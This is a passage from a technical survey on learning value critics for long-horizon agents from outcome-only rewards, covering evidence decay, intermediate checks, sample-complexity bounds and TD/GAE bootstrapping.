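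The bound also applies only to tests that use nothing but final outcomes. Emadi's definition of outcome supervision also gives the learner the full record of every attempt, which can help a lot. Suppose there are 10,000 attempts on the two-grade chain, half starting good and half bad, with 20 steps to go. Comparing the pass rates estimates the gap of 0.012 with a standard error of 0.01, which is nearly useless. A learner that can read the grade after every step can instead estimate each step's switching rate and multiply the effects together, which estimates the same gap with a standard error of about 0.0004. A critic for a language-model agent would first have to discover the grades in the text, but the fading of outcome evidence doesn't rule this out.

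### Parallel attempts

An obvious remedy is to run several attempts from each starting point. Emadi shows that if the outcomes of $W$ such attempts have pairwise correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as an average of

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. However large $W$ gets, this number stays below $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, 500 attempts are worth five. In a simulation with $\rho = 0.15$, 256 attempts were worth 6.6, just under the cap of 6.7. Emadi also had a language model make up to 16 attempts at each problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The correlation was about 0.49, and 16 attempts were worth about 2.2.

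Whether the cap applies depends on what we want to estimate. If we fix a prefix and a policy and sample the continuations independently, their outcomes are independent, as Emadi assumes earlier in the analysis. Then $\rho$ is zero, and all 500 continuations count as independent samples. At a value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.022 with 500 continuations and 0.22 with five.

Outcomes are correlated when we pool different problems, because two attempts at an easy problem both tend to succeed. The GSM8K figure probably reflects this, since about half the variance in outcomes came from differences between problems. The cap therefore limits estimates of averages over many problems, but not how accurately we can value one prefix. It would limit that too if the continuations shared a source of chance, such as an outside service that fails for all the copied machines at once.

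Even when attempts are fully independent, doubling their number extends the horizon by only about four steps at $\eta = 0.85$. Emadi expects a higher sampling temperature, which makes a language model's choices more random, to reduce the correlation between attempts but also to strengthen the contraction. Raising the temperature could therefore lengthen or shorten the horizon.

### Spacing intermediate checks

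A check partway through an attempt helps more, because evidence about a step then only has to last until the next check. For example, the repair agent might run part of the test suite after its first edit. If evidence fades at the same rate everywhere, the worst-placed step is at the start of the longest gap between checks. Spacing $m$ checks evenly minimises that gap, making it $H/(m+1)$, rounded up.

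In the chip example, the final test costs $10 per wafer and an intermediate inspection costs $50. At $\eta = 0.85$, $D = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, judging the first stage from the final test alone takes at least 13,700 wafers, which cost $137,000 to test. Adding an inspection after stage 25 raises the testing cost to $60 per wafer but lowers the minimum to about 236 wafers, for a total of about $14,000.

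If the rate varies, checks should be closer together where evidence fades fastest. Emadi proves that placing each check as late as the data allow is optimal, with distance measured by the sum of $\ln(1/\eta_t)$ instead of the number of steps. In an example with 50 customer contacts, $\eta$ is 0.6 for the first 11 and 0.95 afterwards. With 1,000 customers and $D = 0.3$, the best place for the single check is step 16 rather than the midpoint.

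In Emadi's numerical comparison, with 20 steps, three checks and $\eta = 0.9$, even spacing had a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 for a random placement and 0.77 for checks bunched at either end. These figures equal $1-0.9^g$, where $g$ is the longest gap (5, 11 and 14 steps), so they restate the formula and don't measure how much better an actual learner would do with even spacing.

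The benefit of extra checks also depends on the kind of feedback they give. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) analyses attempts split into $m$ segments, each with its own feedback. More segments greatly speed up learning when the feedback is binary, because the bounds on lost reward grow exponentially with $H/m$, but they help little when the feedback is the sum of the rewards in the segment. Feedback along the way can also be useful for reasons other than fading. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a problem that is easy with a reward at every step but hard with only a final one.

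If the checks label individual steps as right or wrong, adding up the labels can mislead. A 100-step attempt with 99% accuracy per step has 99 correct steps on average, but only a 37% chance of having no errors. Emadi used an automatic rule to score the steps of 50 GSM8K solutions. Eight solutions reached the wrong answer even though the rule rated at least 80% of their steps correct, and in six of those it rated every step correct. The rule only checked whether the arithmetic was consistent, so it missed errors in setting up the problem. These six cases are better evidence of a weak step checker than of a problem with adding labels.

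### Mistakes that wash out and mistakes that don't

The 37% figure assumes that a single wrong step makes success impossible, unlike in the two-grade chain, where bad items keep turning good again. With a 1% chance of such a mistake at each step, a flawless prefix 100 steps from the end has a value of 0.37 and a ruined one has a value of 0. About 14 outcomes from each are enough to tell them apart. Here $\eta$ is 0.99, and the critical horizon for $n = 10{,}000$ and $D = 0.2$ is about 756 steps.

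Evidence about a step fades when later steps repair the bad attempts or spoil the good ones, because both narrow the gap between their success rates. If a mistake makes success impossible, the gap equals the success rate without the mistake, so it shrinks only as that rate falls. For an agent that would otherwise succeed half the time, deleting a file it can't succeed without lowers its chance of success from 0.5 to 0, whether it does so 10 or 1,000 steps before the end.

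Emadi's example for language models has three grades: "on track", "minor error" and "fatal error". It assumes that fatal errors are quite easy to fix, with 30% of them improving at every step and a third of those going straight back on track. This gives the bound $\eta \le 0.7$, which puts the critical horizon at about 32 steps even with a million outcomes and $D = 0.1$.

Requiring some overlap at every step is a strong assumption. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) notes that the standard overlap-based coefficient is often exactly 1, a value that does not guarantee any contraction. Emadi points out that we can always refine the grades until they contain everything relevant from the past. But finer grades tend to overlap less. At the extreme, every prefix is its own grade, and two different prefixes never merge because the text preserves their difference. Whether a task has grades that are both complete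 and overlapping is an empirical question.

Evidence from language models suggests that many early mistakes last. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on software, computer-use and science tasks, in which people had marked the first mistake. After that mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Software agents often recovered because feedback from the environment exposed errors they hadn't noticed themselves. Computer-use agents more often noticed their errors but stayed stuck. The 30.5% doesn't directly measure the harm from a mistake, since agents also make more mistakes on tasks they would have failed anyway.

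Rahman and colleagues also found that a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. This alone doesn't show that the effect lasts. Suppose the error rate depends only on the previous step, and is 5% after a correct step and 60% after a wrong one. One mistake then raises the error rate ten steps later by only 0.25 percentage points.

Deliberately changing an early step gives cleaner evidence. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a model's correct explanation of a competition mathematics problem, removed the stated answer and started a new attempt with the rest. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it remained in the working. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, final accuracy fell from 94.8% with the correct opening to 28.5% with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 71.4% to 37.0%,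 even though the model wrote about 8,000 more tokens after the altered step. About 30 outcomes per version would be enough to detect that 34-point gap. An ordinary first step probably matters less, because these openings contained nearly complete solutions.

### When a flat critic is right

Critics trained on outcomes often give nearly the same prediction for every early step, as in the measurements behind the VinePPO method. Emadi argues that under the model's assumptions this is "statistically optimal behavior", because the outcomes contain so little information.

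Where evidence fades, a constant critic is close to correct because the early values are themselves nearly equal. Beyond the critical horizon, a good and a bad version of a step differ in success probability by less than $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 0.005 with 10,000 outcomes and $p = 0.5$. The choices that the critic cannot guide therefore have little effect on success. At $\eta = 0.85$ and $D = 0.2$, taking the worse option at every step beyond the horizon would lower the success probability by at most about 0.06 in total, however long the attempt, because the losses also shrink with distance from the outcome.

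The same reasoning limits explained variance. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) relates chi-squared contraction to the squared maximal correlation between one state and the next. On a fixed task, therefore, even a perfect critic can explain at most a fraction $\eta^k$ of the outcome variance when it predicts from $k$ steps before the end. At $\eta = 0.85$ and 20 steps, that is 4%. Changes in value over the last 20 steps then account for almost all of the outcome variance, so low explained variance before them does not indicate a bad critic.

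But a flat critic can also result from too little data, or from training that uses the data poorly, even when the true values differ widely. To check whether they differ, we can save early prefixes, run many continuations from each with the same policy, and compare the success rates. If the rates differ clearly, the flat predictions are wrong, even if they were the best guess the available outcomes allowed.

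Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested a critic while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. For 64 solutions, they estimated the value at each of 19 intermediate points by running 128 to 256 continuations. These estimates often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. With 256 continuations, the standard error is at most about 0.03, so sampling noise cannot explain the large jumps.

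Another critic was trained with the same kind of outcome label, but its loss was applied at only three or four widely spaced positions in each solution instead of at every token. Its error in tracking changes within a solution was lower than the standard critic's by 36% at 30% of the way through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The largest improvement was at the earliest position, where a lack of information should have made improvement hardest, so the outcomes seem to have contained usable evidence that the standard critic missed. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each critic was trained alongside its own policy and had different values to estimate.

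Li and colleagues put part of the blame on the squared-error loss. For a single solution, with $\bar v$ as the critic's average prediction, that loss splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{SE}} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \text{Var}_t\big(\hat V(s_t)\big).$$

The second part is the variance of the predictions across the solution, so any variation adds to the loss. On average, the loss is still lowest when the predictions equal the true success probabilities, so this penalty doesn't make flat predictions optimal. It can flatten a critic only if limited data, limited training or limits on what the network can represent have kept the critic from reaching that minimum.

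## Sample-size bounds as the horizon grows

To calculate a critical horizon, we need to know how fast evidence fades in the task. Learning theory has bounds that don't require this. They give the number of attempts that is enough, or necessary, for a whole class of tasks. Papers make different assumptions about the tasks, so in some the number of attempts is independent of the horizon, in others it grows as a power of the horizon, and in others it doubles with every extra step.

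### What a bound promises

A *sample-complexity bound* concerns how many attempts an algorithm needs to get within $\epsilon$ of the right answer with failure probability at most $\delta$. An upper bound is a number of attempts with which some algorithm can do this on every task in the class. A lower bound is a number below which every algorithm fails on at least one task in the class. Both describe the worst case, so a typical task may need far fewer attempts. Most bounds also leave out constants and logarithms, so they describe how the required number of attempts grows without giving the number itself.

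The "right answer" can be a policy that is nearly as good as the best one, or it can be a number, the value of a given policy. The simplest case is the current policy's success rate on one task. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, guarantees the accuracy once

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 185 attempts, whether an attempt takes 10 steps or 10,000. The horizon only matters when we want more than the value of the policy we ran, such as a better policy or the value of one we haven't run.

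### The scale of the reward

The 185 attempts assume that the total reward lies between 0 and 1. Many papers allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so the total can reach $H$. Hoeffding's inequality then requires $H^2$ times as many attempts for the same $\epsilon$, or 1.8 million for $H = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. But an error limit of 0.1 is much stricter on a scale from 0 to 100. If we allow an error of 10, which is again a tenth of the scale, 185 attempts are enough. To convert a bound from totals up to $H$ to totals up to 1, we replace $\epsilon$ with $H\epsilon$, which divides a $1/\epsilon^2$ bound by $H^2$.

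*Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) explains that some papers that limit the total reward to 1 also cap each step's reward at $1/H$, while others cap only the total. The program repair task meets the cap on the total but not the per-step cap, because its whole reward arrives at the end.

### Coverage

Many of these bounds are for *offline* learning, where one policy $\mu$ has collected a fixed data set and we use it to find or evaluate another policy $\pi$. Coverage measures how well the data fit that use. Let $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The state-action coverage coefficient is

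$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}.$$

A coefficient of 2 means that $\pi$ visits no situation more than twice as often as it appears in the data. If $\pi$ visits a situation that never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite. A stricter coefficient, $C_{\text{traj}}$, compares the probabilities of whole trajectories in the same way.

Suppose $\mu$ flips a coin between two actions at each of 20 steps, $\pi$ always takes the same sequence of actions, and the state records only the step number. Then $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2, because $\pi$ takes each of its actions with probability 1 and $\mu$ takes it with probability 1/2. But $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

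For a language-model agent, the state-action coefficient depends heavily on how we define a state. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, point out that if each state is the whole text so far, the last state contains the entire trajectory, so the state-action coefficient is essentially as large as the trajectory coefficient. If a new policy makes every action in some 100-step attempt 5% more likely, the coefficient is at least $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. When $\pi$ and $\mu$ are the same policy, the coefficient is 1 however we define the state.

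### Outcome labels in place of step labels

Researchers had generally expected outcome labels to need trajectory coverage, and therefore exponentially more data than step labels. Jia and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is enough. Their method takes attempts labelled only with their total reward $R$ and looks for a step-reward function whose sums match those totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau,R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2.$$

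It fits $\hat r$ on half the data, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any offline algorithm that expects step rewards. With totals up to 1, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

About $H^3 C_{\text{sa}}/\epsilon^2$ attempts are therefore enough, ignoring the logarithmic factor. Learning from step labels also takes a number of attempts proportional to $C_{\text{sa}}/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case, so the attempts needed with the two kinds of label differ by at most a factor that is a power of the horizon.

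The result requires the total reward to be a sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. The set of candidate functions $\mathcal{R}$ must contain the true one. The data must also cover every policy the algorithm might return, although Jia and colleagues give a version that needs coverage of only the best policy. It uses *pessimism*, which means preferring low value estimates where data are thin.

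The proof is difficult because errors in $\hat r$ can cancel. $\hat r$ might overrate an action at step 12 by 0.3, underrate another at step 60 by 0.3, and still match the total of every attempt that contains both. A new policy that takes only the first action would then look 0.3 better than it is.

Shared states limit this cancellation. Suppose many attempts pass through the same state at step 40. What happens afterwards doesn't depend on how an attempt got there, so the data combine different beginnings with different endings. If the error before step 40 is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, and so is the error after it, the two cancel in only half of the attempts. In the other half the total is wrong by 0.6, which would make the fit poor. So if the fit is good, the errors before and after every frequently visited state must be nearly constant. The total error then stays small even when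 the new policy combines beginnings and endings in new ways. The new policy may visit poorly fitted states more often than they appear in the data, but at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) sharpens this step by bounding the error in the average total instead of the average squared error. Using this version in Jia and colleagues' argument would replace $H^3$ with $H$, which is 10,000 times smaller at $H = 100$.

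If every prefix is its own state, however, parts of different trajectories can't be recombined, and the guarantee is no better than one based on trajectory coverage. In these papers, "step labels" are the step rewards themselves. In the repair task those rewards are zero until the final test, so knowing them gives no information beyond the outcome. The equivalence doesn't settle whether people's judgements of individual steps would help an agent learn faster, because such judgements contain information that the rewards don't.

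The two-stage method is riskier when the learner collects new data as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* shows that a learner that first fits a reward function and then explores according to it can get stuck in a region where its attempts reveal nothing new, and may never find a good policy. Fitting rewards and values jointly avoids this. When the total reward is at most 1, the joint method needs on the order of $H^3/\epsilon^2$ attempts, multiplied by a coverage term for the environment.

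### Values and advantages as step rewards

When we can run continuations from intermediate states, we can also make up step rewards from estimated values. Jia and colleagues show that the advantage function of *any* policy $\mu$ works for this, even a poor policy's. The reason is an identity called the performance difference lemma:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

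where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. Since $J(\mu)$ is a constant, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true reward. If the advantages are only estimates, the resulting loss grows in proportion to $H$ and to the square root of the coverage coefficient.

The function $Q^{\mu}$ can fail in this role. Suppose the agent can either patch the symptom of a bug, which works 60% of the time, or rewrite the faulty function. The policy $\mu$ always patches. If it started a rewrite, it would get the last edit right only 10% of the time, but a better policy could always get it right.

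| Step rewards | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^{\mu}$, patch | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| $Q^{\mu}$, correct rewrite | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| $A^{\mu}$, patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $A^{\mu}$, correct rewrite | −0.5 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.4 | 1.0 |

Adding up $Q^{\mu}$ favours the patch because it counts the same 60% chance three times. Adding up the advantages gives the true difference of 0.4. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the policy that is best under $Q^{\mu}$ loses at least a third of the maximum reward. The problem comes from summing $Q$-values along an attempt, so methods that weight each action only by its own $Q$-value don't have it.

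### The price of a single label

Ren and Xie bound the number of attempts needed to find a policy offline from outcome labels. With step rewards up to 1 and totals up to $H$, their algorithm needs on the order of $H^4 C_{\text{sa}}/\epsilon^2$ attempts, where $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the coverage of the best policy. They also prove that some tasks with $C_{\text{sa}} \le 2$ require on the order of $H^4/\epsilon^2$ attempts. The known lower bound for step labels is $H^3/\epsilon^2$. By this comparison, outcome labels need $H$ times as many attempts, or give an error $\sqrt{H}$ times as large for the same number of attempts.

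If we rescale rewards so that the total reward is at most 1, the two bounds become $H^2/\epsilon^2$ and $H/\epsilon^2$. For $H = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these are 1,000,000 and 10,000 attempts, ignoring constant factors.

Ren and Xie's hard task is a chain with one state per step and two actions, so the learner doesn't need to learn how the environment behaves. A rough calculation on such a chain gives the same growth. Suppose each correct action adds a little to the probability of success, and we have $n$ attempts with random actions and 0/1 outcomes. The estimated difference in success rate between the two actions at one step has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so smaller differences are hard to detect. If the true difference at every step is about this size, the learner often picks the wrong action and loses about $H/\sqrt{n}$ in total success probability. Keeping that loss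 below $\epsilon$ takes about $H^2/\epsilon^2$ attempts. This grows faster with $H$ than the $15.7H$ outcomes needed to detect a typical step, because the undetected losses at all $H$ steps add up.

With a separate reward of at most $1/H$ at each step, the noise would be $H$ times smaller, and about $1/\epsilon^2$ attempts would be enough. Step labels would therefore reduce the number of attempts needed on this chain by a factor of $H^2$. The published factor of $H$ comes from comparing the worst task for one kind of label with the worst task for the other, and these are different tasks.

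Ren and Xie obtain the same growth, "up to preference-model constants", when each label records only which of two attempts a person prefers. Those constants can be enormous because the model makes preferences more certain as the gap between the totals grows, and a nearly certain preference shows which attempt is better but not by how much. At the model's standard sensitivity, the constant multiplies the number of comparisons by about 11 when totals range up to 1 and by about a billion when they range up to 20. The exponential bounds for binary labels in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* contain a similar term, $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest step reward and $m$ is the number of segments. With 20 steps and rewards up to 1, this term is about 22,000 for one label per attempt and 12 for four.

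### When every step has to be right

Ren and Xie also analyse outcomes that are a product over steps rather than a sum, so an attempt scores 1 only if all its steps are right. They prove that any offline learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ attempts, even with deterministic transitions and $C_{\text{sa}} \le 2$.

A combination lock with a 20-step code and two options per step has 1,048,576 possible codes, so a random guess opens it about once in a million tries. Each failure rules out only one code, and the chance of seeing a success in 1,000 random guesses is about 0.1%. If each step is labeled right or wrong, one guess is enough to find the code, because the other option must be correct wherever a step is marked wrong.

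The earlier 100-step task with 99% accuracy per step also needs every step to be right, but 37% of attempts at it succeed. It is much easier than the shorter task because its probability of success is $0.99^{100}$, while the shorter task's is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. Success over 100 steps falls quickly as reliability per step drops. A policy that is 95% reliable per step succeeds about once in 170 attempts, and one that is 90% reliable succeeds about once in 38,000.

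Ren and Xie measure the difference with a coefficient that compares how much two candidate sets of step rewards differ with how much their predicted outcomes differ. It is large when very different rewards would produce nearly the same outcomes in the data. If step rewards are 0 or 1, it is more than 10 million for the 20-step lock and about 270 for the 100-step task with the reliable policy. They prove that the number of attempts grows only polynomially when both this coefficient and a second one, which measures information lost in step-by-step value updates, are moderate.

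### Bounds without the horizon

Li and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needn't depend on $H$ at all. Their learner explores a task with a fixed number of states $|\mathcal{S}|$ and actions $|\mathcal{A}|$, sees the reward at every step, and knows that the total is at most 1. The same action in the same state has the same effects at every step. The number of attempts is then at most

$$(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|)^{O(|\mathcal{S}|)}\,\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^5}.$$

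This sample size is enough to find a nearly optimal policy and to estimate the value of every policy at once. Earlier work had conjectured that the required sample size must grow polynomially with the horizon, and later proofs had reduced the growth to powers of the horizon's logarithm.

Longer attempts help by providing more data. An attempt of 1,000 steps through ten states visits each state 100 times on average, so the learner repeatedly sees the effects of its actions. A learner that reads the grades on Emadi's production line benefits from the same kind of repetition. For a related setting with step rewards and discounted values, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that value estimates become accurate with either many attempts or a few very long ones.

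A sample size that doesn't depend on the horizon can still be large. With ten states and two actions, $(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|)^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ is already about ten trillion. The result also doesn't apply to an agent whose states are prefixes, because a prefix never recurs within an attempt and the number of possible prefixes grows exponentially with the horizon. It doesn't cover Ren and Xie's chain either, because each of the $H$ steps has its own state and rewards to learn.

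### Exponential bounds for estimating a value

Estimating a policy's value can be exponentially hard in the horizon $H$, just as finding a good policy can. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves this for a learner that is given $d$ features of each state and action, where the value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of those features. The data also cover all $d$ feature directions equally, which is the best coverage possible by that measure. In ordinary regression with $n$ samples, these conditions would make the squared error shrink in proportion to $d/n$. Here, any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

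When $d = 8$, each step has four ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which doesn't. The features make the special state's value half the sum of the four ordinary values, which are equal, so it is twice as large as each of them. One of the actions leads from an ordinary state to the next step's special state, so each step back from the end doubles both the value and any error in it. After 20 steps, an error of one millionth in the final reward grows to about 1. Measuring noisy final rewards that precisely takes about $4^{20}$ samples, or a trillion.

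The data never include the special states, so the learner has to infer their values from the features. Wang and colleagues describe ways to avoid this problem. If the data distribution is close to that of the policy being evaluated, the errors grow little. The number of samples needed is also polynomial if the features can represent the result of every step-by-step update exactly, a condition known as *completeness*. Regression on the outcomes of completed continuations also needs only polynomially many samples, but it requires running the policy.

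Even when the data covers every state, learning can require many samples if the features are poor enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a lower bound of order $|\mathcal{S}|^{1/3}$ samples with just two features, a horizon of three and a coverage coefficient of at most 16. The bound holds for estimating values as well as for finding policies. With $10^{30}$ possible states, it is of order $10^{10}$ samples, even at this short horizon.

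The function class matters for outcome labels as well. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* gives a problem with just two steps, where rewards are a nonlinear function of $d$ parameters. About $d^2/\epsilon^2$ attempts are enough with step labels, but the number needed with outcome labels grows exponentially in $d$.

### How the results fit together

The table lists the main bounds with their assumptions, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the rows with a sum, the total reward is the sum of the step rewards.

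| Result | Goal | Reward scale | Coverage | Structure of success | Function class | Attempts or samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Value of any covered policy, and from it a good policy | Total up to 1 | Every state and action | Sum | Includes the true step rewards | At most $H^3C_{\text{sa}}/\epsilon^2$ |
| Ren and Xie, sum | Good policy | Total up to $H$ | States and actions of the best policy | Sum | True rewards, and completeness | $H^4C_{\text{sa}}/\epsilon^2$, or $H^2C_{\text{sa}}/\epsilon^2$ for totals up to 1 |
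| Ren and Xie, product | Good policy | Outcome 0 or 1 | $C_{\text{sa}} \le 2$ | Every step right | Any | At least $2^H$ |
| Li and colleagues | Good policy and all values | Total up to 1, seen step by step | The learner explores | Sum | Table of a few recurring states | Independent of $H$ |
| Wang and colleagues | Value of a given policy | Each step between −1 and 1 | All features, but not all states | Sum | Exact linear features | At least $(d/2)^H$ |

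The same task can appear in different rows, depending on how we define its state. If the lock's state is just the step number, coverage is good and the exponential sample requirement comes from the structure of success. If the state is the whole prefix, we can write the outcome as a single reward on the last step, which makes it a sum. Jia and colleagues' bound then applies, but $C_{\text{sa}}$ rises from 2 to $2^{20}$, so the factor of about a million remains as a coverage term.

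The lock also shows that a critic can be accurate without helping us find the code. For the policy that guesses at random, a critic that always predicts 0 at the start is wrong by only one millionth, and we could confirm that it is accurate to within 0.1 with 185 attempts.

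## Learning from the critic's own later estimates

Besides collecting more outcomes, we can try to learn more from the ones we have by bootstrapping, which trains the critic towards its own later estimates. This makes the targets less noisy, but any error in a later estimate becomes part of the target for the earlier one.

### One-step targets

The simplest version is one-step *temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, and let the discount factor $\gamma$ be a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The target for prefix $s_t$ is $r_t + \gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})$, and the TD error is the gap between that target and the current estimate:

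$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

Training moves $\hat V(s_t)$ slightly towards the target. In the repair task every reward before the final test is zero, so with $\gamma = 1$ the target at step 40 is the critic's estimate at step 41, and only the last step's target uses the test result directly.

If the estimate at step 41 is correct, this target is correct on average, because the current value is the average of the values that could come next. It is also much less noisy than the outcome, because a single step usually changes the value only a little.

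When the critic learns from its own later estimates, the test result travels back slowly. Suppose the critic is a table with one entry for each of 100 steps, and we update all entries at once. The first update changes only the last entry, and the first entry doesn't change until the 100th update. Updating from the last step backwards avoids this delay.

### Two attempts that meet

Suppose the repair agent can start by reading the error log (state A) or by searching the code (state B). Either way, it then reaches state C, where it has found the faulty function. We have two attempts:

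- A → C → 0
- B → C → 1

Monte Carlo estimates give A a value of 0, B a value of 1 and C a value of 0.5. Bootstrapping also gives C 0.5, but passes that value back to A and B, so they both get 0.5 too. If what happens after C doesn't depend on how the agent got there, bootstrapping makes better use of the data, because the difference between the two outcomes arose by chance after C.

The gain is larger when one route is rare. Suppose one attempt goes through A, 99 go through B, and the chance of success from C is 0.3. The Monte Carlo estimate for A uses one outcome and has a standard error of 0.46, while the bootstrapped estimate uses all 100 and has a standard error of 0.046.

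This only works if C is the same state in both attempts. If the agent also deleted a necessary file on its way through A, pooling the outcomes at C would hide the damage. And if each state is the whole prefix, the two attempts never share a state after they diverge. In a table with one entry per prefix, repeated TD updates on a fixed set of attempts converge to the Monte Carlo averages. A language-model critic can pool outcomes from different prefixes only if its network treats those prefixes as similar.

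### How errors add up

Suppose training leaves every estimate within $e$ of its average one-step target. One step before the end, the target is the outcome itself, so the error is at most $e$. Two steps before the end, the estimate inherits that error and can add another $e$ of its own. With $\gamma = 1$, the error $k$ steps before the end can therefore reach

$$|\hat V - V^{\pi}| \le ke.$$

If a critic's estimate at each step is within $e = 0.005$ of the average of its own next estimates, the errors can still add up to 0.5 over 100 steps. They don't add up this way if the critic is within 0.005 of the average *outcome* at every prefix.

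The bound assumes that all the errors have the same sign. If they were independent, with a typical size of 0.005, they would partly cancel and total about 0.05 after 100 steps. A network's errors are probably somewhere between these two cases, since it processes neighbouring prefixes similarly and is likely to make similar errors on them.

Discounting puts a ceiling on the total:

$$e(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}) = e\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

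With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.005$, the ceiling is 0.5 for any horizon, and the bound at 100 steps is 0.32. However, discounting also shrinks the value we are estimating. A certain success 100 steps away has a value of only 0.37, so the possible error is almost as large as the value.

### Longer targets

We can bootstrap less often. An *n-step target* adds up the next $n$ rewards and uses the critic's estimate only after that:

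$$G_t^{(n)} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n \hat V(s_{t+n}).$$

With $n = 25$, a 100-step attempt needs four rounds of estimation, so the worst-case error falls from 0.5 to 0.02. If $n$ covers all the remaining steps, the target is the Monte Carlo outcome.

*TD(λ)* averages targets of every length instead of choosing one. The weight on the $n$-step target is proportional to $\lambda^{n-1}$, and whatever weight is left at the end of the attempt goes to the full outcome:

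$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{H-t-1}\lambda^{n-1}G_t^{(n)} + \lambda^{H-t-1}G_t^{(H-t)}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the one-step target, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the outcome. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) uses the same average to estimate advantages, and we can write it as a sum of TD errors:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{H-t-1}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l} = G_t^{\lambda} - \hat V(s_t).$$

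At $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave $R - \hat V(s_t)$, the plain form of PPO's advantage.

The table compares targets for the first step of a 100-step attempt with $p = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and an equal split of influence. The error column assumes $e = 0.005$, and the noise column assumes that the later estimates are correct.

| Target | Worst-case error | Typical noise in one target |
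|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10-step | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 25-step | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Full outcome | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The error column makes the long targets look better than they are, because their extra noise makes a small $e$ harder to reach. Averaging to within 0.005 takes about 100 one-step targets but 10,000 outcomes.

Kearns and Singh (2000) analysed this trade-off between bias and variance in *Bias-Variance Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*. In their bound for discounted rewards, one round of $n$-step updates turns an old error $\Delta$ into at most

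$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon + \gamma^n\Delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the sampling error in the average reward at a single step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a one-step update keeps 99% of the old error and adds $\varepsilon$. A 50-step update keeps only 61% but adds up to about $40\varepsilon$. Long targets are therefore better early in training, when the critic's errors are large, and shorter ones are better later. Kearns and Singh's bounds predict that changing $n$ or $\lambda$ on such a schedule beats any fixed setting.

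### Taking the maximum

So far the critic has estimated the value of the policy that produced the data. *Q-learning* aims for the value of the best possible policy, and its target takes a maximum over the next actions:

$$r_t + \gamma\max_{a}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a).$$

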